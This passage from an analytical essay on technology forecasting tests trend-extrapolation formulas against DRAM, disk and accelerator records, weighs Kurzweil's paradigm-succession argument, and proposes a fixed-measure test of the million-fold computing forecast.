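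Memory prices since 2010 provide a rough check on the formula. Farmer and Lafond's hardware records come mostly from sources published by 2009, before memory progress slowed. At the average rates of improvement in those records, DRAM per dollar should have grown about 380-fold from 2012 to 2025, but it grew about 4.5-fold after inflation. Hard-disk capacity per dollar should have grown about 3,400-fold from 2010 to 2024, but it grew less than ten-fold. Even after allowing for autocorrelation, DRAM fell short by two standard deviations and disks by 2.7. According to the formula, a shortfall as large as the one for disks should happen in fewer than one forecast in a hundred. The formula's range evidently understates how slow progress can be for technologies running out of room to improve.

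Choosing a technology because of its impressive past is another source of error. Suppose ten technologies all have the same true drift, with K = 0.2. After thirty years, one will have the best record by luck, and extending that record for another thirty years will overstate its progress about five-fold on average. People make forecasts like Son's about computing because computing did so well. This problem also affects Farmer and Lafond's test, because they used each technology's whole record to decide which ones were improving. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave out nuclear power, whose costs later rose.

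A forecaster can also keep a trend going by changing the quantity measured. Kurzweil's charts track calculations per second per 1,000 dollars rather than transistors per chip. *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk published by the Stanford entrepreneurship programme STVP, defends this choice on the grounds that people buy computation, not transistors. That is a good reason, and Kurzweil gave a similar one before transistor progress slowed. The charts show only the machines with the best price-performance of their day, which is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake them for typical computers.

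The meaning of "calculation" has changed as well. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this switch alone was equivalent to about six years of progress. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* argues that Kurzweil's trend continued through 2023, but its evidence is one new data point, an AMD graphics chip that is less general-purpose than the older machines on the chart.

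### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil accepts that every technology has a limit and follows an S-curve. A common version is the logistic curve, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists among the two most used in the field:

performance = L / (1 + a × e^(−ct))

L is the upper limit, t is time, and a and c set the position and steepness of the curve. The growth rate is c × (1 − performance/L). A technology that has reached a tenth of its limit can improve only ten-fold more, but its growth rate is still 90% of what it was at the start, and the slowdown would be hard to see in noisy data.

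Kurzweil answers that "each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". He counts five so far in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. On this view, computing will keep growing after present transistors reach their limits, as it did after vacuum tubes reached theirs.

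The history of computing up to 2000 supports him. Gray found that computing price-performance doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate electronic components, and every year from 1985 with chips that held many thousands of transistors. More generally, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that short stretches of a technology's record often look like S-curves, but the levelling off doesn't last.

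Particle accelerators show that progress through a succession of technologies can last for sixty years and then stall when the next machine becomes too expensive. *Big and Small* (2010) describes how each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and physicists introduced a new type. The record energy rose 10 billion-fold in sixty years. At that pace, it would have risen more than 400-fold since 2010, but the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which still holds the record, has only about doubled.

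Modis thinks the whole succession of computing technologies may be the steep middle of one larger S-curve. Fisher and Severini report Kurzweil's reply that he and Modis disagree only about when the curve will level off. But a thirty-year forecast depends on that date.

Kurzweil's model of accelerating growth also relies on a higher b in Wright's law than the records show. In his model, price-performance rises in proportion to all the computing people have ever bought, which amounts to b = 1. The measured b for transistors is 0.85, and at that value steady growth in spending gives only steady exponential growth.

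Since 2001, the evidence that new technologies take over when older ones slow down has been mixed. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's blog post, points out that the lead in computing has passed from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to chips designed for neural networks. Those changes restored fast growth after ordinary processors slowed down, but all three kinds of chip use silicon transistors and so share the same physical limits. Flash memory, with its stacked layers, more closely matches Kurzweil's prediction of three-dimensional circuits, though its price has fallen more slowly than it did in the 2000s.

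Stronger evidence for Kurzweil would be a product on sale that doesn't depend on shrinking silicon transistors and whose cost per operation is falling faster than that of ordinary chips, even if it is more expensive at first. Engineers built the first transistors in 1947, years before transistors replaced vacuum tubes in computers, so a technology that will sustain progress in computing through the 2040s should probably be in commercial use by the mid-2030s. It would also need to keep improving for many generations, since a single large gain would only delay the slowdown.

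The argument could never fail if its supporters could choose both the new technology and the measure afterwards. A fair test would fix the measure now, for example 16-bit operations per dollar on a standard AI task, adjusted for inflation. At the million-fold rate, this should rise a hundred-fold in ten years. With thirty years of data, K = 0.2 and autocorrelation, two standard deviations over ten years is a factor of about 7.5. Growth of less than about 13-fold, or 30% a year, would therefore count heavily against the million-fold rate. But if the true noise is as high as DRAM's, settling the question would take another decade or so.
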